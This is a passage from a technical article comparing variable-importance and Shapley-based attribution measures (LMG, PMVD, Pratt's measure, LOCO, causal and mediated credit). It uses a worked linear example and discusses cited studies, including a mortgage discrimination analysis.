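LMG also works for nonlinear functions, where it is usually called the Shapley effect. The value of a set of inputs is then the variance of the best prediction of $f$ from those inputs. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, argue for it over an older method that splits a function into separate effects. The older method does not work even for correlated normal inputs, and it can give an input negative importance, which ranks it below an input that the function ignores. Shapley effects exist whenever the function has finite variance, and they are never negative. They can even compare inputs that cannot both be "on", such as whether a sea turtle is male and whether it is carrying eggs.

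For a linear function of jointly normal inputs, Owen and Prieur derive

$$\phi_j=\frac1n\sum_{S\not\ni j}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\frac{\operatorname{cov}\bigl(x_j,\sum_{k\notin S}\beta_kx_k\mid x_S\bigr)^2}{\operatorname{var}(x_j\mid x_S)}.$$

For $X_1$ in the running example, the empty set contributes $2^2/1=4$ and the set containing $X_2$ contributes $0.75^2/0.75=0.75$. Their average is again 2.375.

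Pratt's measure can be negative. If the model is $f=-0.5x_1+2x_2$ and its variance is 3.25, the shares are −0.25 for $X_1$ and 3.5 for $X_2$. In *Variable importance in regression models*, Grömping (2015) reports that many authors reject the measure for this reason, and she agrees with them. The negative share does have a meaning here, because the term $-0.5x_1$ offsets part of the variance, which would rise to 4 without it. A reader who expects percentages of a whole would find such a share confusing.

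Pratt's measure is also a Shapley value. Owen and Prieur note that if the value of a set is the variance of the sum of its own terms, each term's Shapley value is its covariance with the total. In the running example, the terms are $x_1$ and $2x_2$, and their covariances with $f$ are 2 and 5.

### From single credits to shares of variance

The single-prediction credits lead directly to several of these shares. If the credits $\phi_i$ sum to the prediction minus its average in every case, then

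$$\operatorname{var}(f)=\sum_i\operatorname{cov}(\phi_i,f).$$

An input's share is thus large if its credit tends to be high when the prediction is high. Applying this to the credits for the chain, in which $X_1$ causes $X_2$, gives:

| Credit for one prediction | Credit to $X_1$ | Shares of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | $x_1$ | 2 and 5 (Pratt's measure) |
| Symmetric conditional | $1.5x_1-0.25x_2$ | 2.375 and 4.625 (LMG) |
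| Symmetric causal | $1.5x_1$ | 3 and 4 |
| Asymmetric causal | $2x_1$ | 4 and 3 (causes first) |

LMG is the data-set version of the conditional Shapley value. Both average the results for the two possible directions of the arrow between the two inputs. Pratt's measure corresponds to direct credit.

Grömping (2015) calls a sequential split unacceptable because it depends on the order of the inputs, but allows for rare cases in which the inputs have a natural order. A known causal chain is such a case. The split of 4 and 3 then has a practical meaning for $X_1$, because holding $X_1$ constant would reduce the variance from 7 to 3, a drop equal to its share of 4.

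No such interpretation works for $X_2$. Holding $X_2$ constant would leave only the direct contribution of $X_1$ varying and reduce the variance by 6. No measure in the first table assigns 6 to $X_2$, and the two reductions add up to 10 rather than 7. Grömping similarly warns against using variance shares to choose interventions, since an intervention can change the correlations among inputs as well as the input it targets.

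### Does an unused input deserve a share?

Suppose the coefficient of $X_1$ is zero, so that $f=2x_2$ and the variance is 4. LMG gives $X_1$ a share of 0.5, while PMVD and Pratt's measure give it zero. Feldman required that any input with a zero coefficient get a zero share, a property called exclusion. It is the counterpart for variance of the strong dummy axiom for single predictions. Feldman considered such inputs spurious, and designed PMVD to exclude them while keeping every share non-negative.

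Grömping accepts exclusion for prediction, because an input with a zero coefficient adds nothing once the others are available. She rejects it as a general requirement for causal questions. She compares two causal diagrams that lead to the same regression on three inputs. In the first, $X_1$ influences $X_2$ and $X_3$, which influence the outcome. Deleting the direct arrow from $X_1$ to the outcome makes its coefficient zero, but $X_1$ still affects the outcome through the other two. In the second, $X_1$ and $X_2$ swap roles, and deleting the direct arrow from $X_1$ to the outcome leaves $X_1$ with no influence on it, so a zero share is reasonable. The analyst cannot determine from the regression which diagram is right.

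She therefore regards LMG's transfer between correlated inputs as a precaution against uncertainty about the causal structure. In the running example with $f=2x_2$, the causes-first share of $X_1$ is 1 if $X_1$ causes $X_2$, and 0 if $X_2$ causes $X_1$. LMG's 0.5 is the expected share if both directions are equally likely. This hedge is sensible for someone with no causal knowledge, but it is unnecessary for season and temperature, where the causal direction is known. LMG's share is also wrong if a hidden common cause explains the correlation, because $X_1$ then has no effect at all.

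PMVD has the opposite risk. As the coefficient of $X_1$ approaches zero, so does the weight on the order with $X_1$ first. In a chain that starts with $X_1$, that is the causal order, so PMVD gives $X_1$ a zero share by putting all the weight on the order that places the effect before its cause.

The main reply to Grömping's argument comes from engineers who study simulation models. They often want to know which inputs they can hold constant without changing the output, and for that purpose it is an error to give an unused input a share of the variance. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, repeat the nickname "Shapley's joke" for this problem. In one of their examples, the model is the sum of two independent inputs with equal variances, and a third, unused input has correlation $\rho$ with the first. The Shapley effects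 of the three inputs are, in order, $\tfrac12-\rho^2/4$, $\tfrac12$ and $\rho^2/4$ of the variance. When $\rho = 0.9$, the unused input gets 20% and the first input only 30%.

Herin and colleagues' proportional marginal effects extend PMVD to nonlinear models. For two inputs, the method divides the variance in proportion to what each input adds when entered last. In the running example this gives $7\times0.75/3.75=1.4$ and $7\times3/3.75=5.6$, the same as PMVD. The method must use the entered-last amounts, because dividing in proportion to the entered-first amounts would give 0.8 of the 4 units to an unused $X_1$. They prove that, unless some input is a deterministic function of others, their measure gives zero to the unused inputs and a positive share to every other input.

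They recommend reporting both Shapley effects and proportional effects, so that analysts can recognize an input with a positive Shapley effect and a zero proportional effect as one that the model does not use but that is correlated with inputs it does use. This is good advice, but they go too far when they describe such an input as having an effect on the model through its dependence, because the $\rho^2/4$ would be the same if the used input caused the unused one.

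Grömping's later review clarifies the disagreement but does not resolve it. PMVD is closer to a conditional view, based on what an input adds given all the others, while LMG is closer to a marginal view, based on the input alone. She adds that these coarse measures are unsuitable once someone can specify a detailed causal model. That seems right, because when the arrow and link slope are known, the share of an unused $X_1$ follows from the diagram, with no need for a compromise between 0 and 1.

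### Stability and choice of software

The choice between LMG and PMVD also affects how much the shares vary from sample to sample. Grömping simulated regressions with four inputs, drawing 500 data sets for each setting. PMVD's shares varied distinctly more than LMG's when the correlations were positive, and slightly less when they were moderately negative. PMVD did well when some true coefficients were exactly zero.

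The near-duplicate inputs from earlier show why positive correlation is difficult for PMVD. With a correlation of 0.99, these three models make almost the same predictions:

| Coefficients | Entered last | LMG | PMVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,0)$ | 0.18 and 0 | 4.59 and 4.41 | 9 and 0 |
| $(0,3)$ | 0 and 0.18 | 4.41 and 4.59 | 0 and 9 |
| $(1.5,1.5)$ | 0.04 and 0.04 | 4.48 and 4.48 | 4.48 and 4.48 |

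A small change in the data could move an analyst from one row to another, which would change the PMVD shares completely but the LMG shares hardly at all. LMG's stability is an advantage, but it doesn't show that both inputs actually affect the outcome.

The measures often rank inputs in the same order. In the 2015 review, Grömping compared them using five inputs to explain fertility in 182 Swiss provinces. Leaving aside the order-dependent split, every measure ranked education as the most important input. Compared with LMG, PMVD and Pratt's measure gave education a larger share and army examination results a much smaller one. Grömping recommends both LMG and PMVD in her R package, *relaimpo* (2023). PMVD is patented in the United States, so the package offers it only in a separate version for users elsewhere.

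### Leaving one input out

Some statisticians question whether the shares should add up at all. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, compare Shapley values with LOCO, short for "leave out covariates", which is the loss of predictive accuracy when one drops an input and refits the regression. For a linear model this is

$$\text{LOCO}_j=\beta_j^2\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[(X_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j\mid\text{the other inputs}])^2\bigr],$$

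which gives the entered-last amounts of 0.75 and 3. The Shapley effect is a weighted average of such losses over all the smaller models, and Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that anyone should care about them, since most predict badly. They also see no reason to expect importance to be additive, particularly when inputs interact. And a LOCO of 3 has a definite meaning, whereas they find it hard to explain what a Shapley value of 7.2 means.

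LOCO can make both inputs in the near-duplicate table look unimportant, because dropping either one barely reduces the explained variance when the other can replace it. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this correlation distortion and argue that it affects Shapley values too. If one input has coefficient $\beta$ and variance 1, and the other $d-1$ inputs are exact but unused copies, its Shapley share is $\beta^2/d$. One remedy is to drop correlated inputs as a group, and dropping both near-duplicates removes all 9 units of explained variance.

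Their preferred remedy is to divide LOCO by its second factor, the part of the input's variance that the other inputs don't explain. In a linear model this gives the squared coefficient, here 1 and 4. They regard the coefficient as an unambiguous measure of importance in a linear model, though they acknowledge that this is debatable. The coefficient depends on the input's units. Recording $X_2$ in units a tenth of the size would make its values ten times larger and its coefficient 0.2, so its importance would fall from 4 to 0.04. Multiplying the squared coefficient by the input's variance would fix this. A more basic limitation is that an input with a zero coefficient gets zero importance, as Feldman's exclusion criterion requires, even if it has mediated effects. The measure also omits the 2 units of covariance.

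The two views differ most clearly when two inputs are exact copies of each other. Owen and Prieur consider equal shares reasonable, because the prediction is then a function of either input alone. Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer to say that the data cannot determine the importance of either one. Their answer is better for direct effects, since the data can't separate the coefficients, but equal shares describe predictive information well.

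Removing the influence of correlation also has drawbacks, and Verdinelli and Wasserman call it a Faustian bargain. For a nonlinear model, it brings back the problem of impossible inputs, and a flexible model can give inaccurate estimates even when the true relationship is linear. They simulated a linear outcome with 21 correlated inputs and fitted random forests, which average many decision trees. The forests underestimated a true coefficient of 5, and the error grew with the correlation. Fitting a linear regression first and then a forest to the residuals largely solved this.

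Statistical uncertainty is hardest to measure near zero, the range that matters most to the exclusion debate. All these measures are quadratic, so their estimates no longer follow the usual normal approximation there. Verdinelli and Wasserman know of no confidence interval that is accurate both at zero and away from it without being needlessly wide. An analyst therefore can't easily tell a true zero share from a small one.

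*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) also looks for measures that are easier to compute than Shapley values and have valid uncertainty estimates. These aims give a practical argument against LMG, but they don't settle whether an unused cause should get a share of the explained variance. The paper still uses Shapley values as a benchmark in its simulations.

### Weights and activation patterns

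Exclusion concerns inputs that may matter despite having a zero coefficient. Suppressor variables pose the opposite problem, since they have a nonzero coefficient but no relation to the outcome. In the earlier example, $x_1$ is a signal plus a disturbance, $x_2$ is the disturbance alone, and the model $f=x_1-x_2$ recovers the signal.

Haufe and colleagues argued in 2014 that the coefficients of such a model are therefore difficult to interpret. As Wilming and colleagues explain, their alternative reverses the direction of the model. Instead of asking how to compute the output from the inputs, it describes each input as a multiple of the output plus noise. The resulting activation pattern is

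$$a_j=\operatorname{cov}(x_j,f).$$

If the signal and the disturbance are independent and each have variance 1, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Signal plus disturbance | Disturbance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | −1 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |
| Pratt's measure | 1 | 0 |
| LMG | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| PMVD | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| LOCO (entered last) | 1 | 0.5 |

Pratt's measure multiplies an input's coefficient by its activation pattern, which is zero for the suppressor, so the suppressor gets no share. Grömping lists this as a failure of "inclusion", the requirement that every input with a nonzero coefficient get a share. Someone looking for inputs related to the outcome would want the suppressor to get none.

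In an ordinary least-squares regression, the errors are uncorrelated with every input, so an input's covariance with the fitted prediction equals its covariance with the outcome. One could therefore compute the activation pattern directly from the data, without fitting a model. The pattern also doesn't identify causes. In the running example, 0.5 of the 2.5 for $X_2$ comes from the shared cause $X_1$. If the model were $f=2x_2$, $X_1$ would have a pattern of 1 even though the model doesn't use it, and this would be true whether $X_1$ caused $X_2$ or $X_2$ caused $X_1$.

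Later work examined whether other explanation methods avoid crediting suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out that LIME, which explains a single prediction by the coefficients of a linear model fitted around it, shares the drawback of such coefficients. Wilming and colleagues analysed two further techniques mathematically. Permutation importance shuffles one input and measures the loss of accuracy, while pixel flipping removes inputs and records the change in the output. Both credit the suppressor when it is positively correlated with the other input. Researchers use pixel flipping to judge whether explanations are faithful to a model, so an explanation can score better on this test for crediting a suppressor.

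*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same two-input example and notes that the problem extends to common explanation methods. Whether the suppressor's credit is a false positive depends on what the analyst wants to know. The disturbance alone cannot help predict the signal, but without it the best linear prediction from the first input explains only half of the signal's variance.

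## Choosing between full and partial credit, and checking the result

Each convention splits the 8 units of the running example in its own way because each answers a different question.

| Convention | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Sum | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal (no credit) | 2 | 6 | 8 | How far would the output fall if someone reset this one number inside the model to its average? |
| Symmetric conditional | 2.25 | 5.75 | 8 | How much does learning this value change the expected prediction, averaged over the orders of learning? |
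| Symmetric causal (half credit) | 3 | 5 | 8 | How much does setting this input in the world change the expected prediction, averaged over the orders of setting? |
| Cause first (full credit) | 4 | 4 | 8 | How much of the prediction comes from the part of this input that its causes don't explain? |
| Effect first, inputs observed | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8 | How much does this input add for someone who already knows its effects? |
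| Total effects | 4 | 6 | 10 | How much would the expected prediction change if someone set this input alone in the world? |

A laboratory that wants a list of promising inputs, as in the gene study, can use the conditional row. Crediting the diagram's arrows shows the disputed 2 units separately. Anyone who needs one causal number per input has to choose among the other rows.

### One number in the model, or a cause in the world

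The marginal credit of 2 is correct when only the value fed to the model's first input changes, as with a failed sensor or the resets in the loan experiment.

Suppose someone asks what the prediction would have been if $X_1$ itself had been average. With $X_1$ at 0 and the same noise, $x_2$ would have been 2 and the prediction would have been 4, which is lower by 4, the full-credit value.

Half credit makes sense when different people can set the two inputs. Suppose one team can set $X_1$ to 2 and another can set $X_2$ to 3. The first team alone would raise the expected prediction by 4, the second alone by 6, and both together by 8. If neither team has a claim to go first, averaging over the two orders gives 3 and 5, a fair way to divide a bonus. For season and temperature, though, the average includes an impossible order, in which someone sets the temperature before the season. *Feature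 Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* similarly objects to symmetric causal values because they rely on an intervention on the downstream input that doesn't match how the data arose.

The fall of 4 depends on keeping the noise in $X_2$ at its actual value. With fresh noise, the expected prediction would be 0 and the fall would be 8, including 4 units that did not come from $X_1$. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows that redrawing noise can also mislead for AI agents, programs that reach a decision through a series of steps such as retrievals and tool calls. In a constructed chain of four steps, a retrieval largely determines the outcome and two other steps cannot affect it. If the calculation redraws all later randomness, it always gives the first of these two steps the same effect as the retrieval, which is −0.50 in the worked run.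 If it holds the later randomness at its actual values, both steps get exactly 0 and the retrieval still gets −0.50.

### Do the credits have to add up?

Heskes and colleagues start from additivity, which they call a sensible requirement for any attribution method. Credits must add up when they divide something, such as a bonus, or when a chart has to account for the whole prediction. Additivity is a drawback when someone is deciding which input to act on. Setting $X_2$ raises the expected prediction by 6 and setting $X_1$ raises it by 4, so $X_2$ is the better target. Full credit gives the two inputs equal values, and half credit understates both effects. Here it would be better to report 4 and 6 and note that they overlap by 2.

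Full credit gives some inputs their total effect while preserving additivity. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) shows in a linear example with two variables that the upstream variable's cause-first credit equals its total effect from a mediation analysis. $X_1$ also gets its total effect, but $X_2$ gets 4 although its total effect is 6. Only inputs with no causes among the other inputs are sure to get their total effect.

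*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* also objects to cause-first credit because an upstream input always enters first, so it can't get credit for what it contributes in combination with a later one. This matters for a model like XOR but not for a linear one, in which $X_1$ has the same direct effect in either order.

### Measuring another mediator

Under the $1/(k+1)$ rule, half credit shrinks when the analyst measures another mediator along the same path, but not when the mediators are on parallel paths. Suppose $X_2$ is the sum of two measurements that don't affect each other, each responding to $X_1$ with a slope of 0.25. Each path then carries 1 unit through one mediator, so $X_1$ gets half a unit from each and its credit stays at 3.

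This is a problem for the bicycle data, which include both temperature and felt temperature. If both respond to season separately, season gets half of the effect that runs through felt temperature. If felt temperature responds to temperature instead, season gets a third of it. Few people who want to explain bicycle rentals will have a view on which is right. Using full credit, or treating all the weather variables as one input, avoids having to choose.

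### Confidence in the causal order

Full credit is most sensitive to a wrong diagram. Frye and colleagues, who proposed the cause-first weighting, warn that incorrect causal relationships would cancel its benefits, and advise users to include only those that a domain expert has verified. Heskes and colleagues suggest this weighting for cases with a clear order in time and describe symmetric values as much less sensitive to misspecification.

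In a linear model with two inputs, unless each input influences the other, the symmetric causal credit is the average of the marginal and cause-first credits, here $(2+4)/2=3$. The marginal part doesn't depend on the diagram, so a wrong diagram changes half credit by exactly half as much as full credit. This is an advantage, but it comes from averaging in a number that excludes the mediated effect.

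A more transparent hedge is to average over diagrams. Suppose an analyst gives the chain a probability of 70%, the reversed arrow 10% and a hidden common cause 20%. The full credit of $X_1$ under these three structures is 4, 0.5 and 2, so its average is

$$0.7\times4+0.1\times0.5+0.2\times2=3.25.$$

$X_2$ gets 4.75 by the same calculation. The credits still sum to 8, and a reader who disagrees with the probabilities can substitute others.

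### Is the mediator a legitimate channel?

In a discrimination audit, the choice depends on which routes from a protected attribute to the decision the auditor accepts. Frye and colleagues use resolving variables, which the attribute may influence and which may legitimately influence the decision. In their simulated admissions data, department is a resolving variable for gender, so it enters first. Women choose one of the two departments with probability 0.8 and men with probability 0.2, and the auditor accepts the resulting difference in admissions. Symmetric Shapley values couldn't distinguish the fair data from the unfair data, because both networks used every recorded input and so every input received some credit.

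The unfair data also illustrate how a direct effect can conceal a mediator. Men had one of the unrecorded referrals with probability 2/3 and women with probability 1/3, so the network could use gender as a substitute for the referral. Gender's effect through referrals in the simulated world therefore became a direct effect in the model.

Suppose $X_1$ in the running example is a protected attribute. If $X_2$ is a resolving variable, the objectionable part of the prediction is the direct effect, which is 2. If $X_2$ is only a proxy for the attribute, the objectionable part is the total effect, which is 4. Half credit gives 3, which is wrong in both cases.

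Frye and colleagues' rule needs an addition when some mediators are legitimate and others aren't. It puts resolving variables before protected attributes but lets all other inputs enter anywhere. Take the earlier example with $X_2=2X_1$, $X_3=3X_1$ and $Y=5X_1+X_2+X_3$, and suppose that only $X_2$ is a resolving variable. When $X_1$ goes from 0 to 1, the influence that bypasses $X_2$ is $5+3=8$. The rule allows three orders:

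| Order (inputs set) | Credit to $X_1$ |
|---|---|
| $X_2, X_1, X_3$ | 8 |
| $X_2, X_3, X_1$ | 5 |
| $X_3, X_2, X_1$ | 5 |
| Average | 6 |

The average understates the objectionable influence by 2. If $X_3$ must enter after $X_1$, only the first order remains, which gives the correct 8. This problem did not arise in the admissions simulation because its test scores did not depend on gender.

### The mortgage study

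*Decomposing Discrimination* applies the distinction to 89,465 mortgage applications in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants. The study equates its direct effect of 1.9 percentage points with disparate treatment and its mediated effect of 6.1 points with disparate impact. American credit law allows a defence of business necessity for disparate impact but not for disparate treatment. The study divides the mediated effect into 2.4 points for debt-to-income ratio, 1.6 for credit score, 1.4 for income and 0.7 for loan-to-value ratio. An auditor who accepted only some of these channels could use the breakdown to group the effects differently, but it is rough because the study scaled the four figures to sum to the mediated effect.

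A Shapley value of 0.8 points for race is compatible with a direct effect of 1.9 points, depending on how one averages. The gap between the two figures therefore does not establish the study's conclusion that Shapley values understate direct discrimination. The mediation analysis compares two groups and concerns lenders' actual decisions, while the Shapley figure describes a separately trained classifier and measures credit relative to an average. Black applicants made up 7.5% of the sample, so if race added exactly 1.9 points to a linear model's prediction, the marginal credit for race would be 1.8 points for a Black applicant and −0.1 for a white one. The average size of the credit over all applicants would be about 0.3 points.

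The estimate of 1.9 is also less reliable than it appears in the study. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 3.6. According to the study, its method allows for unmeasured variables that affect both applicants' finances and lenders' decisions, such as inherited wealth. But the proof assumes that the denial rate among applicants who actually have certain finances equals the rate the whole group would have with those finances. Those unmeasured variables would generally make the two rates differ.

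Credit scores are another problem because the study had to infer them, and for rejected applicants it used the lenders' stated reasons for denial. A score derived from a denial contains information about the outcome, so errors in it could make the mediated effect look too large or too small. The study treats these errors as ordinary measurement error that probably makes the effect look too small.

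### Appeals to human judgment

Heskes and colleagues defend causal credit partly by arguing that it resembles how people explain events. They cite Kahneman and Miller's norm theory, which holds that people contrast what happened with a more normal alternative. For the mild December day in the bicycle data, that alternative is a colder December day. Their argument is a fair objection to marginal credit, which compares every day with the same overall average.

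Full credit compares $X_2$ with its expected value given $X_1$, while half credit does so in only one of the two orders. According to norm theory, what people consider normal depends on the context, so either comparison could be appropriate.

Heskes and colleagues consider two other, conflicting ideas for this choice. The first is that people judge causes by imagining several possible scenarios, which resembles averaging over orders and favours half credit. The second, for which they cite Spellman (1997), is that people mainly credit or blame the root cause in a chain of events, which favours full credit. They tested neither idea and call for user studies. Both ideas concern how people explain events, so they may not predict how people read a chart of credits.

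A useful experiment would include cases in which the mediator takes exactly the value that its cause predicts. With $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, the prediction is 4 and the conventions differ clearly:

| Convention | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | 2 | 2 |
| Half credit | 3 | 1 |
| Full credit | 4 | 0 |

In the bicycle example, this would be a winter day with few rentals and a normal winter temperature. People who blame only the season are applying something like full credit, while those who also blame the cold are closer to one of the other two. Without such results, human intuition is a weak reason to prefer half or full credit.

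### Distinguishing a mediator from a remote cause

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* requires that a method give a mediator and a remote cause different scores. In its test case, $X$ has an average of 0.5, $M$ equals $X$ plus noise, and the prediction is $M$. When both variables equal 1, the prediction is 0.5 above the baseline. Conditional and symmetric causal Shapley values both give $X$ and $M$ 0.25 each.

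The paper goes too far in concluding that the Shapley formula cannot reflect the fact that $X$ acts only through $M$. At the same point, marginal credit gives $X$ 0 and $M$ 0.5, while full credit gives $X$ 0.5 and $M$ 0. The half-credit tie also occurs only when $M$ equals $X$. If $M$ were 1.2, the symmetric causal credits would be 0.25 for $X$ and 0.45 for $M$.

A reader also couldn't tell from different scores which variable was the mediator. Heskes and colleagues' division into direct and indirect parts makes this clear even when the totals tie, because the 0.25 for $X$ is entirely indirect and the 0.25 for $M$ is entirely direct. Reporting those parts meets the purpose of the requirement better than forcing the totals to differ. The paper's own method scores $X$ at 0.249 and $M$ at 0.283, a margin the paper calls fragile. Holding the third variable fixed widens the gap, with scores of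 0.186 for $X$ and 0.319 for $M$.

A stronger objection in the same paper concerns routes that operate for only some people. In its example, a bank checks the credit scores of 90% of men but only 20% of women, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. When the bank rejects a woman with bad credit, the Shapley values are 0.174 for her credit score and 0.107 for her gender, in absolute value, although the bank probably never looked at her score. This problem can't arise in a linear model with linear links, since every coefficient applies in every case.

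### When the direct and mediated effects cancel

If the link slope in the running example changes to −0.5 while $x_1=2$ and $x_2=3$ stay the same, the direct effect of $X_1$ is still 2, but its mediated effect is now $-0.5\times2\times2=-2$, so its total effect is zero. For $X_1$ and $X_2$ respectively, the marginal credits are 2 and 6, the half credits are 1 and 7, and the full credits are 0 and 8.

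The full credit is correctly 0 because setting $X_1$ in the world would not change the expected prediction. The model still uses $X_1$, since resetting $x_1$ inside the model lowers the prediction by 2. Mahale finds the same kind of cancellation in the four-step chain. On about one run in ten, the retrieval has a total effect of exactly zero, although its direct effect has a size of 0.25.

Cancellation also ruins a popular summary, the share of the total effect that a mediator carries:

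| Link slope | Direct | Mediated | Total | Mediated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| −0.1 | 2 | −0.4 | 1.6 | −25% |
| −0.4 | 2 | −1.6 | 0.4 | −400% |
| −0.5 | 2 | −2 | 0 | Undefined |
| −0.6 | 2 | −2.4 | −0.4 | 600% |

Between the last and third-last rows, the slope changes by only 0.2, which is well within the uncertainty of many estimates, but the share goes from −400% to 600%. Taking absolute values does not help, because the second row would then show an ordinary-looking 25% even though the two effects oppose each other.

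Mahale had planned to rank the steps of AI agents by the absolute value of this ratio, and discovered the problem before collecting any data. Mahale acknowledges that mediation researchers had known about it for decades. In the paper's example, a retrieval directly supports approving an application but also causes a later check to raise a flag. Ranking by mediated share could put such a step above one that acts entirely through later steps.

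Mahale calculates a share only if the direct and total effects have the same sign and the direct effect is no larger than the total in absolute value. In the table, only the first row qualifies. The analyst leaves the other shares undefined and reports how many cases the rule excluded. Steps whose total effect falls below a preset threshold also have no share, but Mahale counts them separately from steps with opposing effects. Capping the share at 100% would be worse than excluding the case, because it would make opposing effects look like pure mediation.

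The rule follows from the arithmetic, but Mahale has not tried it on a working system. In a test on artificial data, it excluded 80 of 240 steps, all because they had no effect. For a single linear prediction, a simpler option is to report the 2 and the −2.

### A reversed arrow and a missed common cause

Suppose an analyst declares that $X_1$ causes $X_2$ and reports a credit of 4 for each input, but in fact $X_2$ causes $X_1$ with a slope of 0.5. The total effect of $X_2$ is then $2+0.5\times1=2.5$ per unit, so its full credit should be $2.5\times3=7.5$, which leaves 0.5 for $X_1$.

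A reversed arrow can also give a credit the wrong sign. When $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$, the prediction is 7 and the declared chain gives $X_1$ a full credit of $2\times1=2$. With the arrow in the correct direction, its credit is $1-1.5=-0.5$.

A missed common cause does less damage here. In the earlier example where a hidden cause explained part of the link, the mediated effect was 1.2 instead of 2. The table compares the credit that the analyst reports for $X_1$ with the correct credit under each mistake:

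| Credit to $X_1$ | Reported | Arrow reversed | Hidden cause explains part of the link | Hidden cause explains all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half | 3 | 1.25 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Full | 4 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 2 |

If the inputs are jointly normal, an analyst can't detect these mistakes from the data or the credits, because the model fits equally well in every column and the credits always sum to 8. Frye and colleagues' version of full credit treats known inputs as observed, so it can't correct for a hidden cause even if the analyst suspects one. If $X_1$ enters first, its credit remains 4 in the last two columns.

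The practical check is to recompute the credits under other plausible diagrams. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) lets the user do this gradually by varying how strongly the method favours some inputs entering before others. In the running example with the inputs set, $X_1$ gets a credit of $2+2p$ when the cause-first order has weight $p$, so its credit rises from 3 at equal weights to 4 when the order is strict. A steep change means that the assumed order matters. But varying the order alone doesn't test for a hidden common cause, because a hidden common cause would also change the value function.

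### What to report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. It asks for the model and its exact output, the definition of the features, the baseline, the value function, the path or sampling of orders, the axioms satisfied, the approximation error, sanity checks, a test of faithfulness or stability, and known failure modes. The causal diagram has no item of its own, although half and full credit depend on it. Adapted to mediated effects, the procedure could go as follows:

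1. Name the output and the inputs. Say whether the credits explain the model's prediction or the real outcome, and which inputs count as one group.
2. State the baseline. Measured from the average, the running example has 8 units to divide. Measured from a reference case with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0.5$, it has only 6, and full credit becomes 2 and 4.
3. Write out the value function as a formula, since "interventional" has two meanings.
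4. List the orders and their weights. Half and full causal credit use the same value function and differ only here.
5. Show the causal diagram, with the reason for each arrow and the estimated link slopes. State which correlations the analysis attributes to hidden common causes.
6. Report the direct and mediated effects separately. For $X_1$ these are 2 and 2. For $X_2$ the direct effect is 6, of which 2 units originate in $X_1$. Give a mediated share only if it passes Mahale's rule.
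7. Repeat the calculation under the most plausible alternative diagrams and report the range. With a reversed arrow or a hidden common cause as the alternatives, the full credit of $X_1$ ranges from 0.5 to 4 and its half credit from 1.25 to 3.

Larger nonlinear models also need the checklist's information on sampling error and random seeds. The checklist's faithfulness item should be applied carefully to causal credits, because a poor score on a reset test like the loan experiment isn't evidence against half or full credit.

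When two methods disagree, the checklist paper also advises researchers to confirm first that both explain the same output with the same features, then compare value functions and baselines, and then measure approximation error. They should report a substantive disagreement only if all of these match. The causal splits of 3 and 5 and of 4 and 4 match on every point, so this protocol would count them as a substantive disagreement. The two calculations differ only in their orders, so the protocol should compare those too.
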